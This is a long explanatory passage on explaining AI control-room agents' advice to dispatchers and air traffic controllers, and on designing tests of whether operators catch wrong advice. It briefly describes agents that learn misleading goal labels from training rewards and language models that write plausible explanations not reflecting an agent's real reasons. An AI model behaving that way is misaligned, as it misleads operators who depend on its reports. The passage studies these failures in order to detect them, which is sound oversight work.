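With hierarchical agents, a high-level agent sets a goal and lower-level agents find the actions to achieve it. Mussi and colleagues, comparing the three kinds of control room, give the example of a directive to reduce a region's load by 20%, which the system carries out by starting local generators and rerouting surplus power. On the railway, the goal might be to relieve congestion in one zone, and the actions would be to divert particular trains at particular times. The operator can see from the goal why each action is there, much as they can from the upper levels of an abstraction hierarchy.

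The high-level agent's goal accurately explains the actions only if the lower-level agents pursue that goal. If the high-level agent has learned to issue "relieve zone A" whenever a certain train is late, because this happened to earn rewards in training, the label would sound sensible but be wrong. A team can check by recording how often the actions achieve the stated goal, and whether they change when it gives the lower-level agents a different goal.

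Distributed agents, which each manage one area, can make decisions that are sensible locally but conflict with each other. If two regional agents each send an extra 20 megawatts through a corridor with room for 30, each can correctly explain that its own action fits, but together they overload the corridor. Mussi and colleagues concede in their position paper that fully isolated subproblems aren't realistic, and they suggest adding a high-level agent that passes on information from outside each area. An explanation of a local action should likewise include what the neighbouring agents are about to do.

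### Stating uncertainty

An agent's "confidence" can mean several things, including how strongly it favors some actions over others. Dmitruka and Freivalds trained a neural network that gives each action a probability of being chosen, and they measured the spread of these probabilities as entropy. During training, entropy fell from about 5.35, which corresponds to an almost even choice among all 219 actions, to about 1.40, which corresponds to an even choice among about four. Entropy shows how undecided the policy is but not whether any of the actions is safe, since an agent can assign a probability of 99% to an action that causes a blackout.

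A confidence figure has to be calibrated to be useful to an operator. If an agent reports 90% confidence in 200 advisories, about 180 of them should turn out to be right. But an agent can be calibrated overall and still be overconfident in some conditions. Suppose it was right in 165 of 170 cases in calm weather and in only 15 of 30 during storms. Its overall accuracy was exactly 90%, but its advice during storms was right only half the time. The team should therefore check calibration separately for the conditions in which operators most need help.

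It often makes more sense to state uncertainty about the result than about the agent. A dispatcher who reads "Loading after the fault: 90%, with a 1-in-20 chance of exceeding 100%" can see what could go wrong and how badly. Most of that uncertainty comes from the forecast of wind and demand, so it applies equally to the dispatcher's own remedy. The estimate doesn't cover errors in the model itself, such as a breaker wrongly recorded as closed. LF Energy, an open-source organisation for energy software, lists uncertainty estimates among the parts of a new assistant for grid operators.

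### Explanations written by language models

Language models can turn any of these results into a sentence and answer follow-up questions. *Large Language Models integration in Smart Grids* (2025) proposes using them to translate an operator's request into a form a reinforcement learning agent can use. The risk is that a language model can write a convincing reason for almost any action. If it is given only the state of the grid and the agent's choice, its explanation is a guess, and the dispatcher can't distinguish it from a report of the agent's actual reasons.

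Recent control-room systems guard against infeasible actions and invented numbers, such as a false line loading. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) describes a language model that writes its advice in a fixed format, so that ordinary grid software can check whether the actions are feasible. In *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026), Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos present an assistant for a model of the Greek transmission grid. Separate software inserts every number in the assistant's answers from the simulation results. An explanation can still give the wrong reason for an action even if all its numbers are correct.

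*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) directly tests whether a model's explanation gives the real reasons for its decision, though not in a control-room setting. It changes one factor in a prompt and records whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions that factor. A faithful explanation mentions the factors that change the decision and omits the others. The method then rewards the model for faithful explanations.

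A grid team could use the same test on an agent and the language model that explains it. Suppose the team changes the rating of the long route in 100 test cases, and the agent's advice changes in 40 of them. The explanation mentions the rating in 30 of those 40 cases, and in 20 of the 60 where the rating made no difference. It correctly mentions the rating in 30 cases and correctly omits it in 40, so it is right in 70 of the 100. The ten incorrect omissions are probably the more serious errors, because the dispatcher wouldn't know to check a rating that the advice depended on.

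Changing one factor at a time misses some reasons. If two lines are overloaded and either overload would be enough to trigger the advisory, removing only one leaves the advisory in place, so the test would wrongly count both as irrelevant. The team would also have to change them together. No published control-room study seems to have run such a test on a language model that explains a separate control agent, so a buyer should ask the supplier for this test.

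### How much to show, and when

Teams often use the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model as a checklist for content. Jessie Chen and colleagues developed it at the US Army Research Laboratory for people who supervise robots. Its three levels follow the stages of situation awareness. For the breaker advisory, they might contain the following:

- Level 1 covers what the agent is doing and what it aims at: "Close the breaker on the long route to restore the N-1 margin."
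- Level 2 covers its reasoning: "If one main line trips, the other would carry 120%. Closing the breaker costs less than redispatch."
- Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, and how sure it is: "After that fault, 90% on the main line and 75% on the long route, if demand stays within the forecast."

The model helps a team notice when a kind of information is missing. Many systems provide only level 1. But the model doesn't specify how much detail to give, and a dispatcher with 30 seconds can't use all three levels in full.

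Mussi and colleagues use construal level theory, a psychological theory about how abstractly people think of things, to relate the detail of an explanation to the time available for the decision. Their scale runs from level 1, an executive overview, to level 6, detailed logs. A controller with a conflict five minutes away needs something near the overview, such as "turn right, passes behind, 6.9 miles". A flow manager with two hours can compare alternatives, and an investigator with a month needs the logs.

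They also suggest explaining what the display doesn't already show. If the operator can see the agent's plan, repeating it in words would waste time. The explanation can instead add the goal behind the plan, the trade-offs the agent made or a practical constraint, such as a breaker that can't switch again for ten minutes. CODA uses progressive disclosure, a common approach that gives a short explanation first and more detail on request. The short explanation has to mention any serious risk, as does the first layer of a layered display. Mussi and colleagues caution that there is little evidence so far on how greater transparency affects response time, workload or situation awareness.

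### Evidence instead of a recommendation

In all these methods, the agent makes a recommendation and then justifies it. Miller questioned this arrangement in 2023 and proposed an alternative he calls evaluative AI. As Mussi and colleagues summarise it in their position paper, the operator should form a hypothesis and the system should supply evidence for and against it. In cognitive forcing, a related approach, the operator makes an initial decision before seeing the agent's assessment of it.

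Mussi and colleagues base their argument on two well-documented biases. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see (anchoring) and to look for information that supports what they already believe (confirmation bias). When an agent gives a recommendation and an explanation that only defends it, operators receive both an anchor and information that confirms it. Mussi and colleagues also cite studies in which explanations did not improve decisions.

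In the invented grid, the dispatcher might ask whether redispatching 20 megawatts would be enough. The system could reply that this would bring the surviving main line to exactly 100% after the worst fault, which satisfies the N-1 rule. It could also report, as evidence against the option, that demand will probably rise by 5 megawatts within the hour, which would exceed the available margin. It could then give evidence for and against closing the breaker. The dispatcher, who knows about the crew beside the long route, might then choose to redispatch 30 megawatts, which neither of them had proposed at first.

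This keeps the dispatcher involved in the problem, but it has drawbacks. Reading evidence on three options takes longer than accepting one, and a controller with two aircraft closing at 15 miles a minute may prefer a single clear instruction. The system also selects which evidence to show. A list with three points for an option and three against looks balanced even if one of the points against is a blackout, so the designer has to make the decisive point stand out. And an operator who doesn't think of a good option can't ask about it. The designer could let the agent add its own option to the list without marking it as recommended, and show the evidence for and against it equally prominently.

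## Planning a test with operators

Dispatchers might decide better with a contrastive explanation, with evidence for and against several options, or with neither. To find out, a design team has to watch them decide, usually in a human-in-the-loop simulation, where real people work with the system on simulated traffic or a simulated grid. Operators are scarce and a session can take half a day, so the team needs to plan most of the test before the first session.

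### Stating the claim

"The explanations help operators" is too vague to test. For the invented grid from earlier sections, a testable claim might be that dispatchers who see the line loadings after the worst fault reject more wrong advisories than dispatchers who see the advisory alone. It would also require that they reject at most five percentage points more of the right advisories and decide before the deadline. These terms specify the comparison, the behaviour that should change and how much extra caution is acceptable.

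If an explanation is meant to improve the operator's mental model, the test needs a different claim, such as that dispatchers can predict the agent's behaviour a week later with the explanation switched off.

A team that has analysed the operators' work already knows which question its explanation should answer, but many research teams skip this analysis. Nguyen, Canossa and Zhu (2024), in *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated*, surveyed 53 publications that involved users. About 85% had people evaluate a system, but only 17% had also studied users' needs first.

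### Choosing participants

Most of what researchers know about appropriate reliance comes from studies of novices. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) narrowed 729 search results to 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of those used novices. The common domains were education, business and leisure. The results also conflict. Seven studies reported that their intervention improved reliance, five reported that it made reliance worse, and six reported no clear effect.

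Tests with students could exaggerate the influence of explanations and overlook undertrust. A student who has to judge whether closing a breaker is safe has little to rely on except the explanation. An experienced dispatcher probably has a remedy in mind already and may reject a sound advisory because it is unfamiliar.

Students are still useful for finding confusing labels and for rehearsing the session. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study in which over 30% of users couldn't understand explanations well enough to use them in relatively simple tasks. A team should find such problems before it runs sessions with the few professional operators available.

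The professionals should hold the qualification the job requires. Volunteers tend to like new tools, so the team should ask managers for a mixed group that includes recent trainees and known sceptics.

### Building scenarios that include wrong advice

If every advisory in a test is right, an operator who accepts everything gets a perfect score. The scenarios therefore have to include wrong advice, of more than one kind:

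- The error is visible on the display. The agent proposes closing the breaker although the long route can carry only 25 megawatts.
- The agent and the display share the same false data. A breaker is closed but both show it as open, and only a phone call from a field crew reveals the mistake.
- The advisory respects every displayed limit but is bad for another reason, such as a turn towards a storm.

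The team also needs advisories that look strange but are right, because operators who reject those lose the benefit of the agent. Several experts should agree on the right answer to each scenario beforehand, without seeing the agent's explanation.

Invented errors may be unlike the ones the agent really makes. A fast simulator can help find real ones. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes a simulator that runs a single sector at about 50 times real speed. At that rate, a team could run 1,000 variations of a half-hour scenario in about ten hours and pick out those in which the agent fails. With scripted advice, however, every operator sees exactly the same error. Of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 15 used a working AI system and seven simulated one.

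Choosing how often to make the agent wrong is difficult. If the real agent errs once in 100 advisories, a session with 20 advisories will usually contain no errors. Raising the rate to one in ten gives the team something to measure, but it also makes operators more suspicious, so they will probably catch more errors in the test than they would at work. The team can partly correct for this by beginning with a long run of correct advisories and separately analysing the first agent error each operator encounters.

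### Choosing a baseline

The comparison group should get the same agent, advisories and display, but no explanation. If the team compares its new system with today's control room, any improvement could come from the agent, the display, the explanation or the extra training.

A team that has built both a display of limits and an explanation can test the interface with neither, with only the limits, with only the explanation, and with both, because the explanation may add nothing once dispatchers can see the limits. A fifth version, with an empty explanation such as "the agent selected its highest-rated option", would show whether people accept more advice just because some text accompanies it.

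When few operators are available, each one usually has to work with more than one version of the interface. If the test compares versions with and without explanations, half the operators should start with each version so that practice and fatigue affect both equally. Operators will also recognise a scenario they have already solved. In air traffic control, researchers can disguise a repeated scenario by rotating the traffic picture and changing the call signs. A power grid is harder to disguise, so the team has to prepare pairs of different scenarios and check that they are equally difficult.

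### A hundred advisories

The number of correct decisions is a poor guide to appropriate reliance. Suppose that an agent gives 100 advisories and 10 of them are wrong. One operator accepts them all, while a second checks each one:

| | Accepts everything | Checks each advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Right advisories accepted | 90 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Wrong advisories rejected | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Correct decisions | 90 | 88 |
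| Total cost, if a missed error costs 20 and a needless rejection 1 | 200 | 69 |

The operator who checks makes two fewer correct decisions but does far better once errors are weighted by severity. If a missed error is 20 times as bad as a needless rejection, this operator's three missed errors and nine needless rejections give a penalty of 3 × 20 + 9 × 1 = 69. The ratio of 20 is an assumption, but checking is still better whenever a missed error is more than about 1.3 times as bad as a needless rejection.

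Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to tasks like spotting blips on a radar screen, separates two things that a count of correct decisions mixes together. Sensitivity is how well a person tells wrong advice from right. Bias is the person's general leaning towards accepting or rejecting. Both use the share of wrong advisories that the operator rejects (here 0.7) and the share of right ones that the operator rejects (9 of 90, or 0.1). The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve:

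sensitivity = z(0.7) − z(0.1) = 0.52 + 1.28 ≈ 1.8

bias = −½ × [z(0.7) + z(0.1)] = −½ × (0.52 − 1.28) ≈ 0.4

A sensitivity of zero would mean the operator rejects right and wrong advice equally often. The positive bias means this operator leans towards accepting advice.

At these costs, the operator should be more willing to reject advisories. With the same sensitivity and a bias of about −0.4, the operator would reject nine of the ten wrong advisories and about 27 of the 90 right ones, and the total cost would fall from 69 to about 47. Better explanations might raise sensitivity, but training, or simply telling operators how often the agent is wrong, could change bias. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly distinguishes between losses from following the AI too often or too rarely and losses from failing to tell the cases apart.

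The formula can't give a sensitivity for the operator who accepts everything, because z(0) is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to each count of rejections and 1 to each total of advisories. Here it would give a sensitivity of about 0.85 even if the operator never looked at the screen, purely because there were more right advisories than wrong ones. The team should always report the raw counts too.

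### When the operator decides first

Another approach asks operators for their own decision, shows them the advice and lets them change their minds. Most of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used such a sequence. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calculates two measures from the cases in which the person and the AI initially disagree:

- Relative AI reliance is how often people who were wrong switch to correct advice.
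- Relative self-reliance is how often people who were right stick to their decision against wrong advice.

If dispatchers start out wrong in 20 cases where the agent is right, and switch to its answer in 15 of them, their relative AI reliance is 0.75. If they start out right in five cases where the agent is wrong, and keep their answer in three, their relative self-reliance is 0.6. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses both measures to study how errors in an AI's advice combine with people's biases.

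The measures show what the advice changed, which an accept-or-reject test can't. But they leave out cases where the operator and the agent make the same mistake, which are among the most dangerous. They also assume that each case has one right answer, while a conflict between two aircraft often has several. Having operators decide before they see the advice also changes the job. The extra thought may itself improve the final decision, and a controller with five minutes to separate two aircraft may not have time to solve the problem and then consider the advice. The design therefore suits a flow manager or a dispatcher with hours to decide better than it suits a controller.

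### What the other measures capture

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | How often operators follow advice | Whether they notice when it is wrong |
| Agreement rating | Doubts behind an acceptance | Whether the agreement is justified |
| Response time | Whether the decision fits the time available | Whether a fast answer comes from understanding or habit |
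| Situation awareness probes | Knowledge of the traffic or grid | Whether operators use it to judge advice |
| Workload scales | How hard the work feels | Which part of the work is hard |
| Trust questionnaires | Attitude to the agent | Whether the agent deserves the trust |
| Eye tracking | Where operators look, and for how long | Whether they understand what they see |
| Brain, heart and skin signals | Changes in stress or mental load | What caused the change |

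Acceptance and agreement are easy to collect, but both rise when the agent proposes what the operator would have done anyway. The team should therefore report them separately for right and wrong advisories. If an explanation raises acceptance of both kinds of advisory by the same amount, it has made the agent more persuasive but has not helped operators judge its advice.

The share of decisions that come too late is more informative than the average response time. If the dispatcher has three minutes to judge a redispatch and takes 90 seconds on average, one decision in ten might still take four minutes. Dropping late decisions from the analysis would make the slowest explanations look better than they are.

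Researchers often test situation awareness by stopping the simulation without warning, blanking the screens and asking questions such as "Which line would be most heavily loaded if a main line tripped now?" This interrupts the work and relies partly on memory. Asking while the work continues avoids both problems but adds to the workload. With either method, operators who hear the same question twice will start watching for the answer.

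Such probes test knowledge of the grid. To test knowledge of the agent, the team can describe a new situation, such as the long route's rating falling to 25 megawatts, and ask what the agent would propose. A dispatcher who wrongly expects the agent to stop proposing the breaker in that situation has a dangerously wrong mental model. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) describes a related approach used with other virtual assistants, in which questions and tests at the end of each task measure what people have learned, alongside task performance and usability.

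The best-known workload scale, NASA's Task Load Index, asks for ratings of six things, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. A low score may only mean that the operator accepted everything the agent suggested, which takes little work. Trust scores also need careful interpretation. Raees and Papangelis distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour, and point out that people may have to rely on a system they don't trust much. Questions about trust are more useful when they specify the conditions. After an operator has seen the agent fail in storms, for example, trust should drop for storms and stay about the same for calm weather.

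Physiological measures can be taken without stopping operators to ask questions. Mälardalen University's *Report on the methodology of Human factors countermeasures for HMI and UX* (2025) covers the use of brain activity and skin conductance to measure stress and mental load in air traffic control. A software module from AI4REALNET, a European research project, estimates stress and cognitive performance from a person's heart signal. But a controller's stress may rise because the explanation is confusing or because three pilots called at once, so these signals are most useful for finding moments in the recording to examine more closely. Operators should know in advance whether their employer will see these signals.

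The team can also check whether its measures change together. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025), on a planned assistant for operators of a particle detector at CERN, proposes plotting operators' ratings over time against technical indicators. If dispatchers like the explanations more each week but catch no more errors, the ratings don't measure whether their decisions are improving.

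### Fixing the analysis in advance

If a team tests ten independent measures at the usual 5% significance level and the explanation has no effect, it has about a 40% chance of at least one false positive. The team should therefore write down, before the first session, which measure it will use to judge the claim. In the same document, it should record the smallest improvement that would justify the explanation, the relative seriousness of a missed error, the rules for excluding data, and how to score awkward cases. For example, an operator may reject a wrong advisory and then do something worse, or correct a wrong advisory and then accept it, so the team should score both the operator's response to the advisory and the operator's final action.

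Small samples limit what even a perfect result can show. Suppose that 12 dispatchers each meet two wrong advisories and reject them all, which gives no misses in 24 fault trials. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with this, at 95% confidence, is the p for which

(1 − p)²⁴ = 0.05

and that is about 12%. To show a miss rate below 1%, the team would need 299 fault trials without a single miss.

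The calculation treats the 24 trials as independent, but two trials with one dispatcher provide less information than one trial with each of two dispatchers. A few dispatchers might never check advice at all. Even if the team found none among 12 chosen at random, up to 22% of all dispatchers could still work that way.

Comparing two versions also takes more trials than most teams expect. If the explanation cuts the miss rate from 30% to 10%, the team needs about 60 independent fault trials with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At two faults per session, those 120 trials take 60 sessions. Testing each dispatcher with both versions can reduce the number, but a team with eight dispatchers should probably present its test as a search for serious problems and report the range of miss rates consistent with the data.

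### The AI4REALNET protocol

AI4REALNET has the broadest published plan for testing AI across all three kinds of control room. The project runs from October 2023 to March 2027, according to its coordinator, Bessa (2026), in *AINETUS*, and its publications include the control-room comparison by Mussi and colleagues. *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, a summary on CORDIS, the European Union's research portal, reports that the evaluation framework has 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios. The project's *Evaluation and test protocols* document divides the work into two validation campaigns.

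CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* lists three aims for the protocol: assessing technical performance and scalability, assessing robustness and safety, and finding the best balance between AI and human. Researchers test robustness by using software "perturbation agents" to simulate cyberattacks and equipment failures, then measuring how well the system recovers. Operators also work with the project's InteractiveAI interface while researchers assess workload, trust and user experience. The project's partners have already published a user-experience evaluation of a grid congestion tool.

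Using one set of indicators for the grid, railways and air traffic makes results easier to compare. But workload, trust and user experience don't show whether operators understand the agent. Dispatchers could find the interface pleasant and trust it more each week, yet fail to notice that a corrupted measurement has made the agent's advice wrong. A team that adopts the protocol could test for this with the simulated attacks by corrupting a measurement, letting the agent give its advice, and counting how many dispatchers reject it with and without the explanation.

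The AI4REALNET components were still separate in February 2026, and Bessa planned to have them integrated in April on a machine at the French grid company RTE. Testing the components separately can't show how operators cope when an alarm, an advisory and an explanation arrive together.

### Testing air traffic agents like trainees

A team needs to know how good an agent's advice is before asking whether controllers can judge it. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) put agents through practical exams from the basic course that NATS, a British air navigation provider, gives its trainee controllers. The five-month course follows requirements from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority and includes about 30 practice exercises in a fictional sector called Medway.

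The agents could train on the practice exercises but had no access to the exams. Each exam consisted of three half-hour simulations. An instructor watched each run, wrote a report and graded the agent from "not achieved" to "fully achieved" on safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors. A certified assessor then read the reports and decided whether each competency was satisfactory. An agent had to be satisfactory in all four to pass.

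The candidates were Hawk and Falcon, the agents that controllers watched in Procter and colleagues' sessions. In January 2025, Falcon was satisfactory only in coordination, and Hawk was not satisfactory in any area. The developers used the assessor's comments to revise Hawk, for example by making it identify conflicts earlier. By August, Hawk was satisfactory in everything except safety.

Neither agent let two aircraft get too close, but both failed on safety because the course requires controllers to ensure separation. Their instructions must keep aircraft apart even if the wind changes, a pilot responds late or the controller gives no further instruction. Both agents would have received full marks if safety had been scored by automatically counting separation losses. The instructors' reports are also a good source of subtle errors for an operator test, because an advisory that works only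 if nothing goes wrong is much harder to spot than one that sends an aircraft straight at another.

Carvell and colleagues measured how much the instructors agreed. At least seven of them independently graded 19 runs, some by agents and some by human trainees. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement, was 0.64. This is well above chance, and the instructors were about as consistent on agents as on trainees. But they still differed somewhat, so a team should not rely on one instructor's view of which advisories are wrong.

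The exam doesn't test whether anyone understands the agent. The human in the loop is an examiner who watches while the agent controls the traffic alone. The exam leaves out communication and human factors, the other two competencies in the trainee course, and the agent sends its instructions directly through the simulator's software. An agent could pass every part even if a controller couldn't predict its next action or take over from it.

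### How realistic the simulator has to be

How realistic a test must be depends on the claim it is meant to support. Still pictures are enough to find out whether dispatchers can read a bar chart. Testing whether they notice an advisory while busy with something else requires a running simulation with phone calls, alarms and other work, since operators in Lundberg and colleagues' workshops overlooked problems that were already on their screens.

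The simulated physics has to be accurate enough to keep each scenario's problem intact, because errors in an aircraft's path could remove a conflict that the exam depends on or create a new one. Carvell and colleagues took instructions that trainees had given in the college simulator, replayed them in their own simulator, and compared the aircraft's paths. The average horizontal error was about a quarter of a nautical mile or less. Instructors set limits of 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 5 flight levels (500 feet) vertically, which are half of the required separation, and the researchers checked by hand the few aircraft that exceeded them.

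A realistic simulator also has gaps, and a report should list them, as CODA's *Description of the final validation platform* (2025) does for the simulator used in its human-factors research. The most important gap may be the lack of real consequences. Operators may accept more risk than at work because nobody is in danger, or check more carefully because they know researchers are watching. A debriefing can help if the team plays back the recording and asks about particular decisions ("Would you have accepted this on a real shift?").

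### Effects that take months

An afternoon in a simulator is too short to show how operators behave after a hundred correct advisories. If an agent errs once in 200 advisories and a dispatcher sees ten per shift, the dispatcher meets one error every 20 shifts on average. By then, the dispatcher may no longer be checking advisories carefully. Operators may also stop opening the explanations once they are used to them. The software can record how often explanations are opened without any extra work for operators.

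Loss of skill is harder to detect, because the agent compensates for it until the agent fails. Mussi and colleagues want systems to preserve human skills as automation takes over more thinking tasks, and AI4REALNET's human-centred measures are meant to cover long-term impacts. A company can measure skill directly by testing dispatchers with the agent switched off. Before the company introduces the agent, each dispatcher solves a set of difficult scenarios alone, then solves different but equally hard ones after six and twelve months. A group that keeps working without the agent takes the same tests, so that the company can separate the agent's effect from the effect of practice with the test.

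The result could also be an improvement, since some controllers in Fennedy and colleagues' interviews hoped to learn new solutions from the AI. To distinguish learning from dependence, the scenarios should include problems that the agent's usual remedies solve and problems on which it is known to fail. A dispatcher who has learned only to repeat the agent's most common switching action will do well on the first kind but badly on the second.

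## Testing whether ecological displays help operators catch wrong advice

An ecological display calculates the limits of safe action from sensor data, so a faulty sensor can put those limits in the wrong place. If an AI agent uses the same data, its advice will match the incorrect limits. Since the 1990s, researchers have worried that operators would keep trusting the display. In a Delft master's thesis, *Ecological Interface Design: Sensor Failures in Air Traffic Control Decision-Making*, Bijsterbosch (2015) describes the concern that easily visible limits may lead operators to mistake the displayed state for the real one. The thesis also gives the counterargument that the display shows how measurements should relate to one another, so operators have a chance to notice when they no longer fit.

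### Faulty sensors in process control

The first tests used simulated industrial plants. In one experiment, reviewed by Borst and colleagues, Reising and Sanderson (2004) compared an ecological display of a pasteurisation plant with a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments. People diagnosed failures best with the ecological display when the plant had a full set of sensors. When it had only the minimum set, they did slightly worse with the ecological display than with the conventional one, though the difference was not significant.

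In the earlier water tank example, suppose that sensors measure only the inflow and the water level, and the software calculates the outflow from them. The three values will always balance on the screen, even if the level sensor is wrong, because the software calculated the outflow to fit the other two. A separate outflow sensor would reveal the mismatch. A design team should therefore know which displayed values are measured and which are calculated.

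Burns (2000), in *Putting It All Together*, compared three ecological displays of a simulated power plant. They differed in whether related information appeared close together on the screen, close together in time, or both. People noticed faults fastest when related items were close on the screen but not in time, but they diagnosed faults fastest and most accurately when the items were close in both. A team that measures only how quickly operators notice a problem could therefore choose a display that makes diagnosis slower and less accurate. Borst and colleagues cite a nuclear cooling experiment by Ham and Yoon, in which operators performed better when the display explicitly linked the plant's processes to the physical laws behind them.

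Random sensor noise seems to be less of a problem. St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013), in *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, gradually increased the noise in a simulated heating and water-flow process. At every noise level, people with the ecological display reached their targets faster and kept steadier control than people with a different display. But the study did not measure whether anyone diagnosed a faulty sensor. Noise also differs from a constant error, which gives a steady and believable wrong value.

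*Integrated System Design* lists further controlled experiments in which ecological displays improved performance, in fields including neonatal intensive care, network management and military command. Most such comparisons test how well people do a task themselves, which is a different skill from judging an agent's advice.

### How a false position creates a false safe area

Borst and colleagues studied the question in air traffic control, where an agent gave the advice and people had seconds to judge it. Their simulator used radar to place each aircraft's symbol on the screen, but it used positions broadcast by the aircraft to calculate the solution space diagram, which shows the headings and speeds free of conflict. In some scenarios, one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 nautical miles behind its real one.

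The earlier crossing example shows the effect. Aircraft A is flying east and aircraft B north, both at 480 knots. They are 40 miles apart and will reach the crossing point at the same moment. If B's broadcast position is 7.5 miles too far back, the software calculates that B will arrive almost a minute late, and that the two will pass at a distance of

7.5 × sin(45°) ≈ 5.3 miles

The required separation is 5 miles, so the diagram shows no conflict between two aircraft that are about to collide. It also misjudges the possible turns:

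| Change to A | Real closest distance (nautical miles) | Calculated distance | Place in the diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.3 | Open |
| Turn left 10 degrees | 3.5 | 9.2 | Open |
| Turn right 20 degrees | 6.9 | 2.6 | Blocked |

Headings from 14.4 degrees left to 14.4 degrees right of A's present course lead to a loss of separation, but the diagram blocks headings from about 1 to 26 degrees right. It therefore wrongly shows headings from 14.4 degrees left to about 1 degree right as safe, and an agent working from the same data would advise A to stay within that range.

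The controller can still catch the error because B's radar symbol is in the right place, and B's triangle points about 7 degrees to one side of it instead of opening towards it. This mismatch is harder to see when the aircraft are farther apart, and Borst and colleagues calculate that nobody could see a 7.5-mile error in the diagram beyond about 50 miles. In dense traffic, overlapping triangles hide the mismatch at shorter distances too.

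Software could easily compare the two positions and raise an alarm when they differ by several miles, and a real system should do so. The argument for involving the operator is that designers can program such checks only for faults they have anticipated.

### The experiment

The 16 participants were students and staff at Delft University of Technology. None had worked as a controller, but all knew the diagram from earlier experiments. They supervised an average of 11 aircraft at a single altitude, in a simulation running at three times normal speed. The agent occasionally proposed a heading or speed, and the participant had 30 seconds to rate the advisory and accept or reject it. If the participant didn't respond in time, the agent would act on its own, an arrangement known as management by exception.

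All participants had the solution space diagram, and half also had explicit links, which use highlighting to match each triangle to its aircraft. Each participant worked through simple and complex traffic, with and without the fault. In simple traffic the aircraft flew in orderly streams, and in complex traffic they came from many directions. Three dummy scenarios without advisories made it harder for participants to recognise a repeated scenario.

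Each of the four main scenarios had four advisories. Each participant saw the false position in two scenarios, where it made three of the four advisories wrong, so six of their 16 advisories were wrong. The researchers had written all the advisories in advance but told participants that a computer generated them. Participants also knew that position errors could occur and had seen two in training, so they were probably more alert than controllers at work.

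To count as a diagnosis, a participant thinking aloud had to identify the faulty aircraft and explain that its broadcast position lagged behind its radar position. The links had the following effects:

| Measure | Participants with the links, compared with those without |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis of the fault | Better in complex traffic (p = 0.046) |
| Right advisories accepted, wrong ones rejected | No significant difference |
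| Agreement with advisories | Lower in simple traffic, with or without a fault |
| Response time | Longer in simple traffic with a fault (p = 0.046) |
| Diagrams opened | More in simple traffic with a fault (p = 0.035) |
| Workload | No significant difference |

The improvement in diagnosis is encouraging, but the evidence is weak. With eight people in each group and this many measures, one or two results just below 0.05 could easily be due to chance. Diagnosis was tested in two kinds of traffic, and correcting for that alone would lower the threshold to 0.025, so the result would no longer be significant.

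Both groups often accepted wrong advice. Only three participants, two with the links and one without, rejected all or nearly all of it, while one person in each group accepted every wrong advisory. The two successful participants with the links were among three who started from the triangles near the proposed course and worked out which aircraft caused them. Most participants pointed at one aircraft after another, which takes longer. The researchers deliberately didn't teach a method. Three people are too few to show that starting from the triangles works, but it would take little effort to teach this method and test it again.

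Noticing the error was not always enough for participants to choose a safe action. Some mistakenly thought the false position was off to one side, which would have made the advice inefficient but not unsafe. They accepted the advisory, adjusted the course, and had to correct it again because the real problem remained.

The experiment also doesn't resolve the original concern, because it had no group with an ordinary radar display. On ordinary radar, the false position would have corrupted the advice but not the radar picture. The diagram may help people question bad advice, or it may make that advice look right, and comparing two versions of the diagram can't show which effect is stronger.

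### Using the buttons to take control

The acceptance figures are hard to interpret because participants in the simulator could steer an aircraft only after it had received an advisory, and could then steer it whether they had accepted or rejected the advice. Ten of the 16, including most of those with the links, studied the traffic from the start, made their own plans and used the accept and reject buttons mainly to gain the manual control they needed to carry out those plans. The accept button may have been more convenient because it was above the reject button.

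Participants had to answer an advisory before they could steer the aircraft, so someone who had diagnosed the fault could accept a wrong advisory and immediately replace it with a safe course. The software counted this as a failure to catch the error. The listed measures did not include losses of separation, so the results don't show how often participants eventually put the aircraft on a safe course. A team repeating the test could avoid this problem by letting participants steer any aircraft at any time.

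Participants with the links sometimes saw that the best solution was to move an aircraft they weren't allowed to control. Some then steered the aircraft they did control into the conflict zone of a distant one, planning to solve the new conflict later. The group with the links also gave more instructions to change speed alone, 39 compared with 24 in the other group. Borst and colleagues suggest that the links showed participants more ways to solve the problem.

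### When disagreement is a fault

Borst and colleagues conclude that an ecological display can help operators judge an advisory, but also makes them more likely to disagree with the agent's choice because it shows every other safe action. If a company introduces an agent to get consistent, efficient decisions, its best display may encourage operators to ignore the agent.

The display is meant to help operators disagree with the agent when its advice is unsafe, or when they know something that is missing from its data, such as a storm or a crew working beside a line. Supervision adds no protection if the operator can never find a reason to disagree.

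An operator is wrong to disagree when they replace good advice with something worse. Suppose that in the crossing example, this time with correct data, the agent advises a right turn of 20 degrees, which gives 6.9 miles of separation. The controller sees that the blocked area ends at 14.4 degrees and chooses 15 to save distance. The aircraft will pass 5.2 miles apart, but if the turn falls one degree short, they will lose separation. The display has helped the controller find a shorter route but has not shown why the agent left a margin.

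Replacing an advisory with an equally good action can also be risky, because it takes attention. Participants in the experiment usually finished steering one aircraft before answering the advisory for the next. No advisory expired, but in heavier traffic the agent might carry out a wrong one while the controller was improving a course that was already safe.

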